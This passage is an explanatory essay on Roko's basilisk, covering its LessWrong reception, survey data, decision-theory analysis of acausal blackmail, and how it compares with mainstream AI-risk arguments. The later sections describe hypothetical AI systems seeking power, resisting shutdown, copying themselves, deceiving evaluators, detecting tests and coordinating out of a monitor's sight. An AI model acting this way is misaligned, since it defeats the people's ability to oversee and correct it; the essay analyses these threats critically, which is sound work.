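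*Slate* did have some basis for writing about more than one person. In a later notice, Yudkowsky wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to "at least some readers". He gave no number or details, and was defending the ban at the time. The documents are evidence of distress in a few people and a loud dispute about moderation. The abstract of the anthropologist Beth Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* refers to "uproar and anxiety" on the forum, which fits this evidence as long as readers don't take it to mean that most users were afraid.

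Rob Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) announced that the ban was no longer in effect and corrected two other common errors. One is that LessWrong's users accepted the argument, which other commenters promptly rejected. The other is that Roko was trying to frighten people into funding AI research. Roko was actually arguing against building the kind of AI that Yudkowsky had proposed, and sided with the angry mob that a commenter said such threats would bring to the institute's gates.

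### What LessWrong readers reported in 2016

A 2016 survey of LessWrong readers and related online communities included a whole section on the basilisk because the organiser feared that one or two questions would leave too much room for speculation. The percentages in the table are shares of those who answered each question.

| Question | Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you know what the thought experiment is? | Yes | 1,521 | 73.2% |
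| | No, but have heard of it | 158 | 7.6% |
| Is Roko's argument correct? | Yes | 75 | 5.1% |
| | Yes, but its conclusions don't apply for other reasons | 339 | 23.1% |
| Have you ever felt any anxiety about it? | Yes | 142 | 8.8% |
| | Yes, as someone who worries about everything | 189 | 11.8% |
| What is the longest you have worried about it? | A day or more | 93 | 6.1% |
| Are you worrying about it now? | Yes | 29 | 1.8% |
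| | Yes, as someone who worries about everything | 60 | 3.7% |

331 people (20.6%) had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, even if only for a second. Of the 804 who said how long they had worried, 711 (88%) had worried for an hour or less and eight for more than a month. The organiser wrote that 93.8% of those who had worried did so for no more than an hour, but that figure includes 714 people who said they had never worried.

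More than twice as many people said how long they had spent worrying as said they had ever felt anxious, so many must have counted time spent thinking about the puzzle as worrying. Some of the most extreme answers may also be jokes or mistakes. Eight of the 75 people who called the argument correct had said they didn't know what it was, and in surveys there are usually a few per cent of people who will agree with almost anything.

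Only eight people left the first basilisk question blank and then answered the question immediately after the section, so few people appear to have skipped the section because it upset them. Others who found the subject too upsetting may have hidden their views or abandoned the survey at that point, which would make the figures too low.

Temperament seems to have mattered a good deal. Respondents with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder were much more likely than others to have felt anxious about the basilisk. People who had ever worried about it were about twice as likely to have donated to Yudkowsky's AI safety institute. The organiser suspected that people who already worried about AI were more likely both to donate and to take the basilisk seriously, but the survey can't rule out that the basilisk made some people more worried about AI in general.

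The respondents were volunteers from the community most exposed to the argument, so their awareness of it doesn't show how aware the public is. Even among them, only 323 of the 1,590 who said where they had read it chose Roko's post, while 314 chose RationalWiki and 71 chose a news article.

### How large the effect could be

Judging by the LessWrong figures, the basilisk is very unlikely to account for much public concern. If 7% of Americans knew the argument, the same share that can identify Hinton, and reacted as the LessWrong respondents did, about 1.4% of Americans would have felt some anxiety about it at some point (0.07 × 0.206), and about 0.4% would be worried now (0.07 × 0.055).

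If every American knew the argument and reacted as the LessWrong respondents did, 5.5% would be worried about it now. In September 2026, 73% told Quinnipiac that they were concerned AI could threaten human survival. The share worried about the argument could be higher than 5.5%, because most people lack the respondents' practice in finding flaws in such arguments and might be more frightened. It could also be lower, because they might find the premises too strange to take seriously.

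The evidence allows a larger effect for films. Young and Carpenter's experiment can't rule out an effect of a few percentage points from a reminder alone, and it didn't measure the effect of growing up with such stories. Few people mention films when they describe AI or explain their opposition to robotic weapons, but people often don't know where their beliefs came from. The categories Pew published for its 2025 open answers don't include films, thought experiments or memes either, but Pew asked why people considered AI risky, not where they got the idea.

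Researchers could measure how far these ideas reach by asking a representative sample which ones they recognise and what each one means. The list should include an invented meme, to show how many people claim to recognise things they have never seen. To measure an effect, researchers could explain the paperclip maximiser to a random half of another sample, then ask everyone in that sample several weeks later how worried they are about AI. They could also ask about an unrelated danger, to check whether the explanation had raised worry about AI in particular.

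Even if the direct effect on the public is small, the indirect effect could be large. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Most Americans have heard of ChatGPT, though few have read Yudkowsky. If his writing helped create OpenAI, it has affected what millions of people now use and worry about. But Altman was describing Yudkowsky's influence in general, so his remark doesn't show that any particular thought experiment mattered. Similarly, Musk's joke about the basilisk shows only that he knew the argument.

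Journalists may pass on these images too. Carpenter found that "killer robots" seemed to affect media coverage of the campaign, although it did not affect public support. Cave and colleagues note that British tabloids often illustrate even harmless AI stories with pictures of the robot from *The Terminator*. These pictures may lead readers who have never seen the film to connect AI with a metal skeleton.

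This kind of influence is hard to trace, because researchers and journalists may use a vivid story to explain a worry they already had for other reasons. Experiments on the public would largely miss it, because participants who are shown the story and those who aren't already live with the same AI companies and have read the same newspapers.

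## Roko's argument about acausal blackmail, step by step

Few people who have examined Roko's 2010 argument accept it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who deleted it from LessWrong, also thinks it fails. Its exact flaw is harder to identify. The most obvious objection, that a future AI can't change the past by punishing anyone, relies on a theory of rational choice that many philosophers dispute for reasons unrelated to AI.

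### The original post

Roko wrote the LessWrong post for people who already gave money to reduce existential risk. Roko imagined a future in which the development of superintelligence goes well and a single benevolent AI is in charge. This AI might have committed itself to punishing potential donors who knew about existential risk but gave less than 100% of their disposable income. People who had never thought about the subject would not be punished. The future might therefore be pleasant for most people and "a living hell" for the less generous half of the donors.

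The AI Roko imagined would follow coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought further. Such an AI might make threats because it could save many of the roughly 150,000 people who die every day if it existed sooner. If fear made donors give more, the punishment might save more people than it hurt. Roko called this unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian", meaning it might produce the most good overall.

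Roko also suggested that a donor could escape the threat by buying a lottery ticket and firmly committing to give any winnings to the cause. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every physically possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so some version of the donor would win and pay. A commenter asked whether Roko was really doing this, and Roko answered "sure". Roko advised AI developers to replace CEV with a goal that would not allow an AI to threaten people this way.

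Popular versions often extend the threat to everyone who has heard of the AI. Some add that the reader may already be living in the AI's simulation, which Roko did not argue.

### Newcomb's problem

Roko's argument needs a way for people's choices to depend on something that happens later. Newcomb's problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb in 1960, shows how this might seem possible. A player sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and can take either the closed box alone or both. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that one, or left it empty if it expected the player to take both.

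Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and aims. Causal decision theory compares choices by what they would cause. In Newcomb's problem, the money is already in the closed box or it isn't, so taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more than taking only the closed one.

An evidential decision theorist treats each choice as evidence of what the predictor predicted. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, players who take one box get $990,000 on average (0.99 × $1,000,000), while players who take both get $11,000 (0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000). The theorist therefore takes one box, and would do so with any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

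In a poll reported on nablatheta, 46% of Americans who gave a definite answer to this problem said they would take one box, close to the 44% of professional philosophers in a separate survey. The poll doesn't show how the same people would respond to a threat.

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory also recommends taking one box, but for a different reason. An accurate predictor has to work out what the player will conclude, so the same reasoning in effect happens in both the predictor and the player. The player should choose as if deciding the result in both places.

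Timeless decision theory does not treat every correlation as a reason to act. Suppose a gene causes both migraines and a craving for chocolate. Eating chocolate would be evidence of having the gene, so a simple form of evidential decision theory advises against it. But whether someone has the gene doesn't depend on a prediction of their reasoning, and refusing chocolate doesn't prevent migraines, so a timeless decision theorist can eat it.

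The predictor might work by running a computer simulation of the player detailed enough to reason as the player does. Aaronson remarks in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* that free will influencing such a simulation is no more mysterious than free will influencing one's own brain. A commenter on the post doubted that prediction requires a complete simulation. A friend, for example, can predict that you will order coffee without modelling your brain. Simulation matters for Roko's argument because the AI might use it both to predict a person and to punish a copy of that person if the original had died.

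### Trade and blackmail without contact

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate. Suppose they get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets $15. Refusing to cooperate pays better whatever the other player does, so causal decision theorists refuse. But someone playing against an exact copy of themselves knows that both will make the same choice, so each will get either $10 or $1. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, explored this kind of cooperation under the name "superrationality" in essays about the failure to prevent a nuclear arms race.

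Acausal trade extends the idea to agents that never communicate. Each predicts what the other would do and keeps its side of a bargain if it expects the other to do the same. Blackmail might work in a similar way. Suppose Alice can read the complete program of Bob, an AI that nobody has built yet. If the program will reward Alice for leaving Bob money and harm her for not doing so, she has reason to pay even though Bob doesn't exist yet. But if Bob follows causal decision theory, Alice can see in the program that he won't bother to punish her for a decision she has already made.

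Bob's threat therefore requires precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an action even if it will bring no benefit when the time comes. Four months before Roko's post, Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* (2010) described a model that Yudkowsky had presented at a workshop. A baron threatens to reveal his affair with a countess unless she pays him 10 units. If he reveals it, each of them would lose 100 units. The baron considers four tactics and assumes that the countess will choose her best response to each.

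| Baron's tactic | Countess's best response | Baron's result | Countess's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the affair only if she doesn't pay | Pay | +10 | −10 |
| Reveal it only if she pays | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Stay silent whatever she does | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal it whatever she does | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |

In this model, blackmail is the baron's best tactic because the countess pays. He never has to carry out the threat, so it doesn't matter how much doing so would hurt him. But this result depends on the countess treating his tactic as fixed and on the baron knowing that she will. It doesn't show that blackmail succeeds against every rational victim.

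### The argument in six steps

Roko's post was dense and continued in the comments. Its central argument has roughly these steps:

1. A powerful and otherwise benevolent AI will exist.
2. It gains from people having helped to build it sooner.
3. People today can predict its policy on punishment.
4. It can punish those people, or copies of them.
5. Predicting punishment changes what people do.
6. The AI therefore has reason to punish those who did not help.

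The conclusion follows from the first five steps only if the AI also treats its own policy as something people's earlier choices depended on, as a timeless decision theorist does in Newcomb's problem. The argument needs this assumption because people have already made those choices by the time the AI can punish anyone.

### What each side would gain

A person who considers only their own interests should comply if

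*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that refusing leads to punishment, *L* is the loss from the punishment, and *C* is the cost of helping. For illustration, suppose helping costs $20,000 and the punishment is as bad as losing $20 million. Complying then makes sense if the probability of punishment is above 0.1%. Roko later described the chance of harm from such ideas as about 1 in 500. At that probability the expected loss is $40,000, and the person should help. At 1 in a million it is $20, and the person should keep the money.

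Doubts about the individual steps greatly reduce the probability that the whole argument is right. If each of the first five steps has a 30% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about 1 in 400 (0.3⁵). If each has a 10% chance, it is 1 in 100,000.

The AI gains from a policy of punishment only if

*d* × *B* > *K*

where *d* is the chance that the policy changed a person's choice, *B* is the benefit of that person's help, and *K* is the average cost of punishment per person threatened. Suppose that a person's help is worth 1,000 units to the AI and that punishment costs 1 unit.

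| Chance that the policy changed the choice (*d*) | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | +9 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 0, because people ignore threats | 0 | −1 |

If people ignore threats, the benefit falls to zero and only the cost remains, so the AI does better by not punishing anyone.

People can also fear the AI without giving it any reason to punish them. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 people donate because they are afraid. If they can't tell an AI that would punish them from one that wouldn't, all 50 will donate either way. The AI's actual policy doesn't change anyone's choice, so *d* is still zero.

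### Whether the AI would follow through

Once the AI exists, punishing people for past decisions uses resources and can't cause it to have existed sooner. In causal decision theory, *d* is therefore always zero. Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to the argument, but he did not consider it decisive because he challenges the reasoning behind it in his own theory.

A coin-toss problem shows why someone might pay money for no later benefit. An honest and perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $1 million, but only if you are someone who would hand over $5 on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor asks you for $5. Paying now gains you nothing. But a programmer who designed an AI before the toss would want it to pay, because being willing to pay is worth about $500,000 on average. Similarly, an AI might carry out a punishment that achieves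 nothing because being the kind of AI that would do so had been useful.

This reply shows that following through could be rational for some AIs, but it doesn't show that a future AI will reason this way. An AI that started out with causal decision theory would have reason to adopt commitments that affect people's later predictions, but that would give it no reason to carry out threats people had imagined before it existed. Roko's argument works only if the AI's developers build in a different decision theory from the beginning or the AI decides that timeless reasoning is correct, either of which could happen.

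### How well people can predict the AI

Acausal blackmail requires the victim to know a great deal about the blackmailer. Alice could read Bob's program, but nobody today can read the program of a future superintelligence. In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become a victim even if they tried.

The AI could also let people believe in the threat and then do nothing, which would take less effort than punishing them. Similarly, a player in the prisoner's dilemma would like to be trusted and then not cooperate. Two AIs that understood each other very well might be able to rule out such cheating, but a person who has only imagined an AI doesn't understand it well enough to do so.

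A defender of Roko's argument can answer that people don't need to know every detail, just as a beginner can predict that a chess champion will win without knowing any of the moves. Perhaps many superintelligences would reach the same conclusion about punishment, and a person could reach it too by thinking about the problem in general terms.

But the beginner knows that the champion wants to win and has won many times. The person worrying about the AI has to distinguish an AI that punishes from an otherwise identical one that benefits from the fear of punishment but never carries it out. Both have the goal of getting people's help, so knowing their goals isn't enough to tell them apart. A defender of the argument would have to explain how someone with only a rough idea of the AI could tell which one it is, and without access to its program this seems to be guesswork.

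### Refusing to give in

A policy of ignoring threats removes the reason to make them. If the baron knows the countess will never pay, he loses 100 by threatening her and nothing by staying silent. In reply to Roko's post, Yudkowsky recommended accepting acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignoring all acausal blackmail. He added that a friendly AI could also cancel out any gains blackmailers made.

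Commenters on *The Blackmail Equation* disagreed about whether the baron could avoid this by acting first. One argued that "who precommits first wins", because a countess who learns that the baron has already bound himself can only lose by refusing. Another replied that an agent's program already determines what it will do in every situation, so neither agent commits first. In Roko's case, people choose before the AI exists, which seems to favour them. But if they chose by predicting what the AI would do, its policy arguably came first logically, though later in time.

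The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a stronger case for giving in. His *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) discusses the theory that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed as a successor to timeless decision theory. Schwarz imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and who is certain that nothing similar will ever happen again. He argues that refusing would be "insane" because the blackmail is already happening. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the victim should refuse, because people known to refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its case from premises the other would accept.

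Schwarz's objection gives Roko's argument only limited support. The victim in the example knows that a blackmailer exists and has made a demand, whereas a reader of Roko's post has only imagined one. Schwarz also defends causal decision theory, and an AI that followed it would not punish anyone for past choices. For the blackmail to work, the AI has to keep a commitment against its own interests for the sake of earlier predictions, and people have to give in to the threat. This is possible, since real people do pay blackmailers. But an AI that could tell who would refuse would gain nothing by threatening them.

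People can also refuse blackmail without adopting a new decision theory. Schwarz points out that someone with enough pride would rather suffer the consequences than pay a blackmailer. For such a person, refusing is the better choice even under causal decision theory, and a blackmailer who knows this has no reason to try.

### Rival AIs and Pascal's wager

The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because a finite sacrifice is small compared with an infinite reward or punishment. The standard objection is that there are many possible gods, and one of them might punish people who believe only because they hope for a reward.

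Future AIs could also make opposite demands. In the original discussion, Yudkowsky pointed out that one could just as reasonably imagine an AI opposed to Roko's. A person therefore has to compare the probability of punishment for refusing, *p*ᵣ, with the probability of punishment for helping, *p*ₕ, and the condition for complying becomes

(*p*ᵣ − *p*ₕ) × *L* > *C*

If both probabilities are 1 in 500, they cancel out and the person has no reason to pay. With the earlier example's loss of $20 million, reducing the second probability to 1 in 550 would make helping worth only about $3,600, far less than the $20,000 it costs.

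The best reply is that the probabilities need not be so close, because people might be more likely to build an AI that punishes those who didn't help than one that punishes its helpers. If the chances were 1 in 500 for the first and 1 in 2,000 for the second, helping would be worth $30,000, and the person should comply. An AI built on Earth within a few decades is also easier to connect with present choices than an arbitrary god.

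But someone who gives this reply needs evidence for the difference, and the AI's demand would also have to be specific, since different AIs might demand money for competing laboratories. The worse the imagined punishment, the smaller the difference needed to justify compliance, so almost any sufficiently horrible story could justify obedience. By 2020 Roko had also compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager and accepted that it faces the same "many gods" objection.

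### Whether a benevolent AI would torture people

Yudkowsky said there was about zero probability that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping to create it. Torture and blackmail conflict with common human values, so an AI that used them would not be friendly in his sense. He wrote that if he had expected some design to behave this way, he would have built a different AI.

Roko would reply that an AI which only adds up benefits and harms might accept terrible treatment of a few people to save many more. If a threat brought the AI into existence one day sooner and so prevented 150,000 deaths, that benefit might outweigh the harm of punishing a few hundred donors. Roko meant this as an objection to giving an AI such a goal, and it is a serious one, but it is not a reason to help build that AI.

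The calculation also assumes that each donor can greatly affect when the AI arrives. The science fiction writer Charles Stross notes that if a simple AI improves itself through many generations, people today will contribute only indirectly to the final version. One person's donation might then make almost no difference to when it arrives. *B* would be small, and the suffering of the people the AI punished would add to *K*.

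Other versions of the argument replace the benevolent AI with one that wants only to exist. Such an AI would have fewer scruples, but people would have less reason to want it built. They could protect themselves and everyone else by working together to prevent it. But each person might still fear that others would build it anyway, so the problem somewhat resembles a prisoner's dilemma.

To punish someone who has died, the AI would have to make an accurate copy of them. That would require a vast amount of information about their brain, much of which would no longer exist. The threat would also work only if the person regarded harm to the copy as harm to themselves, or at least cared about it as they would about harm to a stranger. A defender of the argument can avoid these problems by supposing that the AI arrives soon enough to punish people who are still alive, but the threat then covers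 fewer people and depends on the AI arriving in time.

### What Yudkowsky said

In 2010, Yudkowsky told Roko not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail people, because only sufficiently detailed thinking could give them a motive to carry out the blackmail. He said he was removing the post to prevent nightmares and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a reason to carry out threats. In the same comment, he doubted that anyone foolish enough to try such thinking knew the necessary details, and he was not sure he knew them himself.

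Yudkowsky later put more emphasis on caution, explaining on Reddit that he had feared a variant of the argument rather than Roko's own version. He saw no reason to expose readers to even a small risk when they had nothing to gain from the idea.

In 2014 he wrote that, "so far as I know, Roko's Basilisk does not work". He was reluctant to explain why, in case someone found a way around his objections, and said there were other obstacles he was not describing. He also admitted that shouting at Roko had been foolish and called the deletion "a huge mistake".

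Yudkowsky sounded more alarmed in his 2010 comment than in his later account. He said that Roko's post potentially increased superintelligences' motive to do "extremely evil things". This is good evidence that he took some form of acausal blackmail seriously at the time, but it does not show that he accepted Roko's version.

### What remains open

Anyone who follows the advice to accept trades and refuse blackmail needs a way to tell them apart. Suppose a farmer has always let walkers cross a field and now asks for a fee. The farmer is threatening to take something away if free access is the default, but offering to sell permission if the default is that walkers need it. A LessWrong post, *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, suggests defining the default as the outcome in which agents use fewer of their resources to influence others. The post does not work out the details.

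It is also unclear how agents should respond when both try to commit themselves first. Yudkowsky has suggested refusing unfair demands some of the time. Suppose two people must agree how to divide $10, and one demands $6 when an equal split would be fair. The other should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first person then gets slightly less than $5 on average (5/6 × $6 = $5), so they gain nothing by demanding more. But this only works if both have similar ideas of what is fair. If each sincerely thinks they deserve $6, they may often end up with nothing.

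The theories that recommend refusal also have problems. Yudkowsky explained timeless decision theory in a 120-page paper but postponed the formal method for making decisions. Schwarz objects that the theory's successor requires agents to imagine a mathematical function giving a different answer than it really gives. It is hard to say what else would be true if 7 + 5 were 13, and the successor theory depends on answers to such questions.

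Schwarz also describes someone who knows that having children would make them miserable, but whose father probably faced the same choice and used the same theory. If the theory advised against having children, this person might never have been born. The theory therefore recommends having children, although nothing the person does now can affect their own birth. Supporters have to accept this advice or explain why the case differs from Newcomb's problem.

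## How acausal blackmail relates to mainstream arguments about AI risk

The mainstream arguments that people could misuse AI or lose control of it do not depend on any of the unusual ideas in Roko's argument about acausal blackmail. But critics sometimes treat Roko's argument and the loss-of-control argument as one belief, because many of the same people have discussed both and both assume that superintelligence is possible.

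### The loss-of-control argument

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out a careful version of the argument in six premises. Its core fits into four:

1. Companies will build highly capable AI systems that pursue goals.
2. Training does not reliably give these systems the goals their developers intend.
3. Most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.
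4. People may fail to correct such a system in time.

Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand what they could do with power over people. Companies have a reason to build them, since an assistant that can run a project is worth more than one that only answers questions. MIRI, the AI safety institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, adds that solving a problem over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. To build a bridge, a system has to keep choosing steps that lead to a finished bridge and find another way when something blocks it, which it can do without having feelings.

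The second premise rests on how developers train AI. They adjust billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, rather than writing a goal into it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways this can go wrong. Developers may reward an imperfect substitute for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that the answers were right, but didn't make the systems more accurate. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

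Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution in their 2025 book, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Early humans who sought energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but evolution gave them a taste for sweetness rather than for energy itself. Once their descendants had enough control over their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. An AI with more power than it had in training might satisfy its own preferences in equally unexpected ways.

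The third premise is instrumental convergence, the idea that money, computing power and staying switched on would help an AI with almost any goal. The book's online supplement, *Instrumental Convergence*, compares this to driving, where people have many destinations but almost all of them have to stop for fuel. Like the paperclip maximiser, an AI could therefore harm people without hating them, just as people destroy orangutans' forests for the land even though most people wish orangutans well.

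Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would tend to seek power. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, argues that these proofs don't establish what the argument needs. An agent may not pursue power even when it would be useful, let alone pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. Bribing the examiner would help almost any student pass, but few try it, because they have other values and might get caught. A defender of the argument can reply that a capable AI could wait until it was unlikely to get caught. Whether other values would hold it back depends on how well training works, so the third premise is only as worrying as the second.

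The fourth premise distinguishes AI from other dangerous technologies. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. An AI that sought power would work against the people trying to stop it. How much it could do would depend partly on what they had let it access. An agent that can rent computers has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. Sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute this premise because they expect people to limit what AI systems can access.

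People who accept the same outline can differ greatly in how sure they are. In 2021 Carlsmith put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised it to more than 10%. MIRI's research leaders put the probability of extinction at 90% or more unless governments intervene. If each of Carlsmith's six premises had a 60% chance of being true, given the earlier ones, the chance that all six are true would be about 5% (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). To reach 90%, someone would have to be about 98% sure of each.

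Researchers can also test parts of the argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) described the theory as fairly strong but the evidence as weak, with demonstrations only in toy environments. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 later studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. They asked whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

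Uuk and co-authors judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, meaning that the evidence points towards the danger but has serious flaws, not that the danger is improbable. The evidence was broadest for strategic deception, though some of the apparent deception may have been pattern matching in artificial situations. Two studies of whether AI can copy itself to other machines had conflicting results. Uuk and two of the co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, so one would expect bias to produce a stronger verdict than this.

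The study covers only models available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the incidents of 2026. Its most doubtful finding is that situational awareness, a model's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, is "weakly implausible". Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that this result is sensitive to how they scored the studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had already found in February that models regularly detected when they were being tested.

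### Misuse and how the arguments compare

The misuse argument needs fewer assumptions. Some people want to do harm, capable AI can give them skills they lack, and safeguards sometimes fail. The argument holds even if the AI has no goals of its own and does exactly what its user asks. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Misuse can also lead to loss of control, since someone might instruct an AI to escape human oversight.

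| | Loss of control | Misuse | Acausal blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's values | Differ from what its developers intended | May be harmless, or it may have none | Benevolent in Roko's version; in others, it may want only to exist |
| Decision theory | Any that lets the AI plan ahead | None in particular | One that leads the AI to carry out threats for the sake of earlier predictions |
| Simulation | Not needed | Not needed | Needed to punish people who have died, and possibly to predict them |
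| Who is in danger | Potentially everyone | Whoever the user harms | People who knew about the AI and did too little |
| What a worried person should do | Support testing, oversight and slower development | Support safeguards and restrictions on access | Help to create the AI, if they accept the argument |

The biggest practical difference is in the last row. Someone who believed the popular version of the basilisk might donate $1,000 to the laboratory that seemed closest to superintelligence, while someone who feared loss of control might donate it to safety research or a campaign to slow that laboratory down.

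Roko's original post fits this contrast less well. The AI in it wanted people to donate to reducing existential risk, so it might have approved of some safety research. Roko also opposed building such an AI, which is a call for caution. Still, the imagined punishment works only by making people bring about superintelligence sooner or more reliably, whereas many people who fear loss of control would prefer it to come later or never.

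### Removing the acausal premises

Roko's argument would fail if no choice made today could depend on what a future AI will do, every AI followed causal decision theory, and nobody could simulate a dead person. The loss-of-control argument would be unaffected, because it concerns only what companies build, what training produces and what the resulting systems do next. An AI that runs a power grid could still predict that being switched off would cause it to fail at its task, which is an ordinary causal reason to copy itself elsewhere. The misuse argument would also be unaffected, because a criminal's ability to release a virus doesn't depend on any theory of rational choice.

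Acausal reasoning might make loss of control somewhat more dangerous. Copies of one AI could perhaps coordinate without exchanging messages, like identical players in a prisoner's dilemma, and a monitor that reads their messages wouldn't detect this. Such coordination would make the AI harder to correct, but the mainstream argument about loss of control doesn't rely on it, because people could also fail to correct a single system that nobody was watching closely.

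Roko's argument shares the first and last of the loss-of-control argument's four premises. It requires a highly capable AI that pursues goals, and people who can't stop that AI from punishing anyone. It doesn't require training to go wrong, since the AI is benevolent, or instrumental convergence, since the AI's goal in existing sooner is to save lives.

Evidence about the middle premises therefore does little to support or refute the basilisk argument. If researchers found a reliable way to give AI the intended goals, the loss-of-control argument would lose most of its force, but Roko's argument would still need a different answer, such as Yudkowsky's objection that a friendly AI would not torture people. If superintelligence turned out to be impossible, Roko's argument would fail and the loss-of-control argument would be much weaker, though people could still lose control of less capable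 systems. Misuse would remain a danger in either case.

Acausal ideas appear in some discussions of loss of control as a reason for hope. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can in fact bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, starts from a future in which AI has escaped human control. Matolcsi suggests that humans who succeed in building a safe superintelligence should later run many realistic simulations of worlds like ours. If an AI takes over in a simulation and spares the people on Earth, the humans running it should give that AI ten planets in the real universe. An AI that takes over our own world can't tell whether it is in such a simulation, so it may spare us in case it is.

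Let *q* be the probability the AI gives to being in one of these simulations. Sparing the Earth costs it one planet if its world is real and gains it ten if its world is simulated. If it values all planets equally, it should spare the Earth when

10*q* > 1 − *q*

This is true whenever *q* is above 1/11, or about 9%.

According to Matolcsi, Soares doubts that the offer would be worth much, because it is credible only if humans had a real chance of success, and the outcome may already be almost settled. If success would have taken 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, its probability was about 1 in 4 × 10²², far too small for humans to get a planet in return. Matolcsi thinks the outcome is much less settled, and also rejects threatening the simulated AIs with torture, mainly for moral reasons. Without the acausal premises, the danger from AI would remain, but there would be no reason to hope that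 the offer could reduce it.

### What the best-known warnings rely on

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, contains no arguments, including any about acausal blackmail. In the accompanying *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the organisation's director, Dan Hendrycks, mentions extinction alongside misuse, misinformation and disempowerment. He cites international cooperation to reduce the risk of nuclear war as a model.

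The reasons behind the Statement on Superintelligence of 22 October 2025 are easier to check. In Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Yoshua Bengio calls for systems that cannot harm people "whether through misalignment or malicious use", the subjects of the two mainstream arguments about AI risk. Someone who feared punishment for delaying superintelligence would also have strong reason not to sign a call to prohibit it.

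The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for loss of control. AI systems must have the necessary capabilities, they must tend to use those capabilities harmfully, and people must deploy the systems where they can do damage. The report's section on loss of control doesn't appeal to acausal threats. It traces the worry to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who wrote about it decades before LessWrong existed.

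Every step of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as AI Frontiers summarizes it, is causal, even though Yudkowsky invented timeless decision theory and might be expected to use it. Companies grow systems they don't understand, the systems acquire strange goals, and they pursue those goals with greater speed and intelligence than people can match. The only blackmail in the summary is the ordinary kind, in which an AI steals someone's secrets and threatens to reveal them.

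Critics of the book also argue about cause and effect. A review in Lawfare considers the book's thesis unproven because three questions remain open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Better decision theory would not answer these questions.

### The real connections

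LessWrong is the most obvious link between acausal blackmail and mainstream arguments about AI risk. Yudkowsky wrote much of the site's early material on AI risk and also developed the decision theory that Roko used. These interests were related, since he wanted to know in advance how a very capable AI would make choices. People who took superintelligence seriously were also more likely than most to argue about what it might threaten to do.

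Some researchers still study threats made by AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a British charity, works to reduce "s-risks", which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. In the preface to its research agenda, CLR suggested that threats by powerful AI systems, or by people using them, could be among the largest sources of future suffering, and it gave the Cold War as an example of how dangerous threats can be.

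*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* explains why highly intelligent agents may still carry out threats, even though a fight usually leaves both sides worse off than a deal would have. A strategy can be the best choice given what an agent knows at the time and still turn out badly. Suppose an AI has to divide $10 with a rival, and both get nothing if they disagree. If 80% of rivals would accept $3, demanding $7 brings in $5.60 on average (0.8 × $7), more than the $5 from an equal split. The AI should demand $7, even though negotiations will fail one time in five.

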